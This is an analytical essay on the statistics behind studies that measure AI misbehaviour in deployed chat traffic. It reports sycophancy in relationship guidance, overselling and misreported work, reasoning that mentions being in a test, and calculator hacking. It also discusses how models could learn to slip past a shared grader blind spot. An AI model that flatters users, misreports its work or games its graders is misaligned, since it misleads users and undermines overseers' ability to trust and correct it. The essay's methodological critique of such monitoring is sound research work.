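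Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance comes from a stress test. The researchers chose feedback conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, gave part of each conversation to the new model as if it had written the earlier replies, and graded what it wrote next. The test is deliberately hard because a model tends to stay consistent with its previous replies.

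Testing a new model on conversations where an earlier model failed can make the new model look better than it is. Suppose an old and a new model are each sycophantic in 25% of relationship conversations, but only half of those conversations are the same. On a test made up of the old model's failures, the old model would be sycophantic in 100% of conversations and the new one in 50%. The new model would seem half as sycophantic, even though the two models' overall rates are equal. The effect on Anthropic's result depends on how many of the chosen failures came from Opus 4.6 or from models with similar weaknesses, which the post doesn't report. A random sample of relationship conversations, with a new reply from each model, would avoid the problem.

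Training might also have affected the measurement. Anthropic trained the new models on invented relationship scenarios, with another copy of Claude grading the replies, and also used a Claude grader to measure the improvement. If the graders share a blind spot, such as missing flattery that comes with a mild caveat, a model could learn to write that kind of reply and its measured sycophancy would fall. Human labels on replies from both models would show whether this happened.

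Transluce's charts show overselling in 62.2% of sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17.4% with Opus 4.7. Transluce warns that people used the models for different tasks, and it makes no claim about which model behaves better. The samples are also small, with only 37 Haiku sessions and 46 Opus sessions.

### Order of magnitude

Approximate error rates for a classifier are enough to estimate roughly how often a behaviour occurs. The true rate is the flag rate multiplied by precision and divided by sensitivity, so if precision and sensitivity are both at least one third, the true rate is within a factor of three of the flag rate.

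By this rule, severe potential to distort beliefs would occur in 0.025% to 0.23% of Claude conversations. Showing that precision is high enough would take few labels. If a person confirmed 20 of 40 severe flags, the 95% interval for precision would run from about 35% to 65%. Showing that sensitivity is high enough would take many more. Even if all 1,140 flags were correct, the researchers would have to show that Claude's traffic contained no more than about 2,280 missed cases. By the rule of three, they would have to label nearly 2,000 random unflagged conversations and find no severe cases.

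Sharma and colleagues write that severe cases occur in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, which is a slightly stronger claim than an order-of-magnitude estimate. The measured rate is three quarters of that limit. If every flag were correct but the screener and classifier together caught only 70% of severe cases, the true rate would be 0.109%, just over the limit. "Roughly one in a thousand" would be safer and would still support their point that a system with many millions of users produces a large number of such conversations.

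The lowest ChatGPT rates are less reliable, even as order-of-magnitude estimates. The grader flagged GPT-5.4's reasoning for mentioning being in a test in 2.2 of every 100,000 turns, or about 15 in 700,000. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 turn in 50,000 would produce about 14 false flags in that many turns. Someone could read all 15 flagged turns in an afternoon to check whether they were correct, but this wouldn't show how many cases the grader missed.

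### Exact rates

None of the four studies published the evidence needed to establish an exact rate, and only some of the researchers warn against treating their figures as exact. Sharma and colleagues write that their method doesn't give "high-precision estimates". Yet they also multiply their rate of 0.076% by an assumed 100 million conversations a day to get about 76,000 severe cases a day, a number as uncertain as the rate itself.

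The paper's intervals are narrow because they cover only the chance variation from sampling conversations. It estimates that users had acted on distorted beliefs or clearly adopted them in 0.048% of conversations, with an interval from 0.045% to 0.052%. The researchers had refined the classifier behind this estimate on only a few positive examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many obvious mistakes when they searched the feedback data.

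This argument is somewhat persuasive because the classifier ran only on conversations that already had a moderate or severe rating. The paper's analysis of reality distortion drew on about 7,200 such conversations, and the published rate of 0.048% of traffic corresponds to about 720 conversations. A false-alarm rate of 1% among the 7,200 would produce only about 70 mistaken cases. A rate of 5% would produce over 300, making nearly half of the published cases mistaken. The paper describes its estimates as probable lower bounds because many users never return to say that they regret something, but this holds only if the classifier produces fewer false alarms than missed cases.

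The figures in the guidance study are slightly inconsistent. Anthropic reports sycophancy in 9% of all guidance conversations, 18% of those where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. Users pushed back in at least 15% of conversations, so the overall rate should be a little over 10%. Rounding explains part of the gap, and the figures may come from slightly different sets of conversations. The difference is too small to affect the study's conclusions, but it is a reason not to treat 9% as exact.

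The missing evidence would often take little work to collect. At 259.1 flags per 100,000 turns, OpenAI's grader for misreported work would flag about 1,800 of 700,000 turns. If people could read 200 of those flagged turns, they could estimate the grader's precision to within about 7 percentage points, and OpenAI could publish a minimum for the true rate of misreported work.

### Absence

Sharma and colleagues detected no users whose value judgments Claude had visibly distorted. But they had found no real example of such distortion to test the classifier on, so its sensitivity is unknown. They rightly decline to conclude that such cases don't exist.

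Williams and colleagues make a more ambitious claim about GPT-5.4. They searched about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations for kinds of misalignment that weren't on their list, found none, and concluded that no new kind occurs at or above 0.00286% of turns, or about 1 in 35,000. The threshold is the value of θ for which

P(fewer than 10 cases in 700,000 turns) = 0.05 / 10

At this rate, a behaviour would appear about 20 times on average and fewer than ten times in only 0.5% of samples. The researchers assume at most ten new kinds of misbehaviour are above the threshold. The chance that at least one of them appears fewer than ten times is then at most 10 × 0.5%, or 5%.

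The calculation also assumes that the audit always detects a new kind of misbehaviour if the sample contains at least ten examples. This is a strong assumption for an automated search through 700,000 conversations for something nobody has defined. If detection required 100 examples, the threshold would rise to about 0.018%, or 1 in 5,500. If the audit couldn't detect a certain kind at all, perhaps because the replies look normal, it would miss that kind however common it was.

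The main evidence for the audit's recall is that it would have found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1. The researchers already knew about this behaviour when they ran the test, and OpenAI says it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. They call the result limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. It provides little evidence about whether the audit would find a behaviour that appears only ten times.

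The claim about new kinds of misbehaviour doesn't cover behaviours as rare as 1 in 200,000 messages, which OpenAI gives as the method's limit. This is because a behaviour that rare would appear only three or four times in 700,000 turns.

The researchers could test the assumption with behaviours they already know. Their list has nine kinds of misalignment, including evaluation awareness. They could remove one from the list, leave exactly ten examples of it in the sample, run the audit, and see whether it reports the behaviour as new. Repeating this for all nine would give a first measurement of the audit's recall. Even if the audit found all nine, it could still miss up to about 28% of comparable behaviours, and it might do worse on kinds of misconduct nobody has thought to list.
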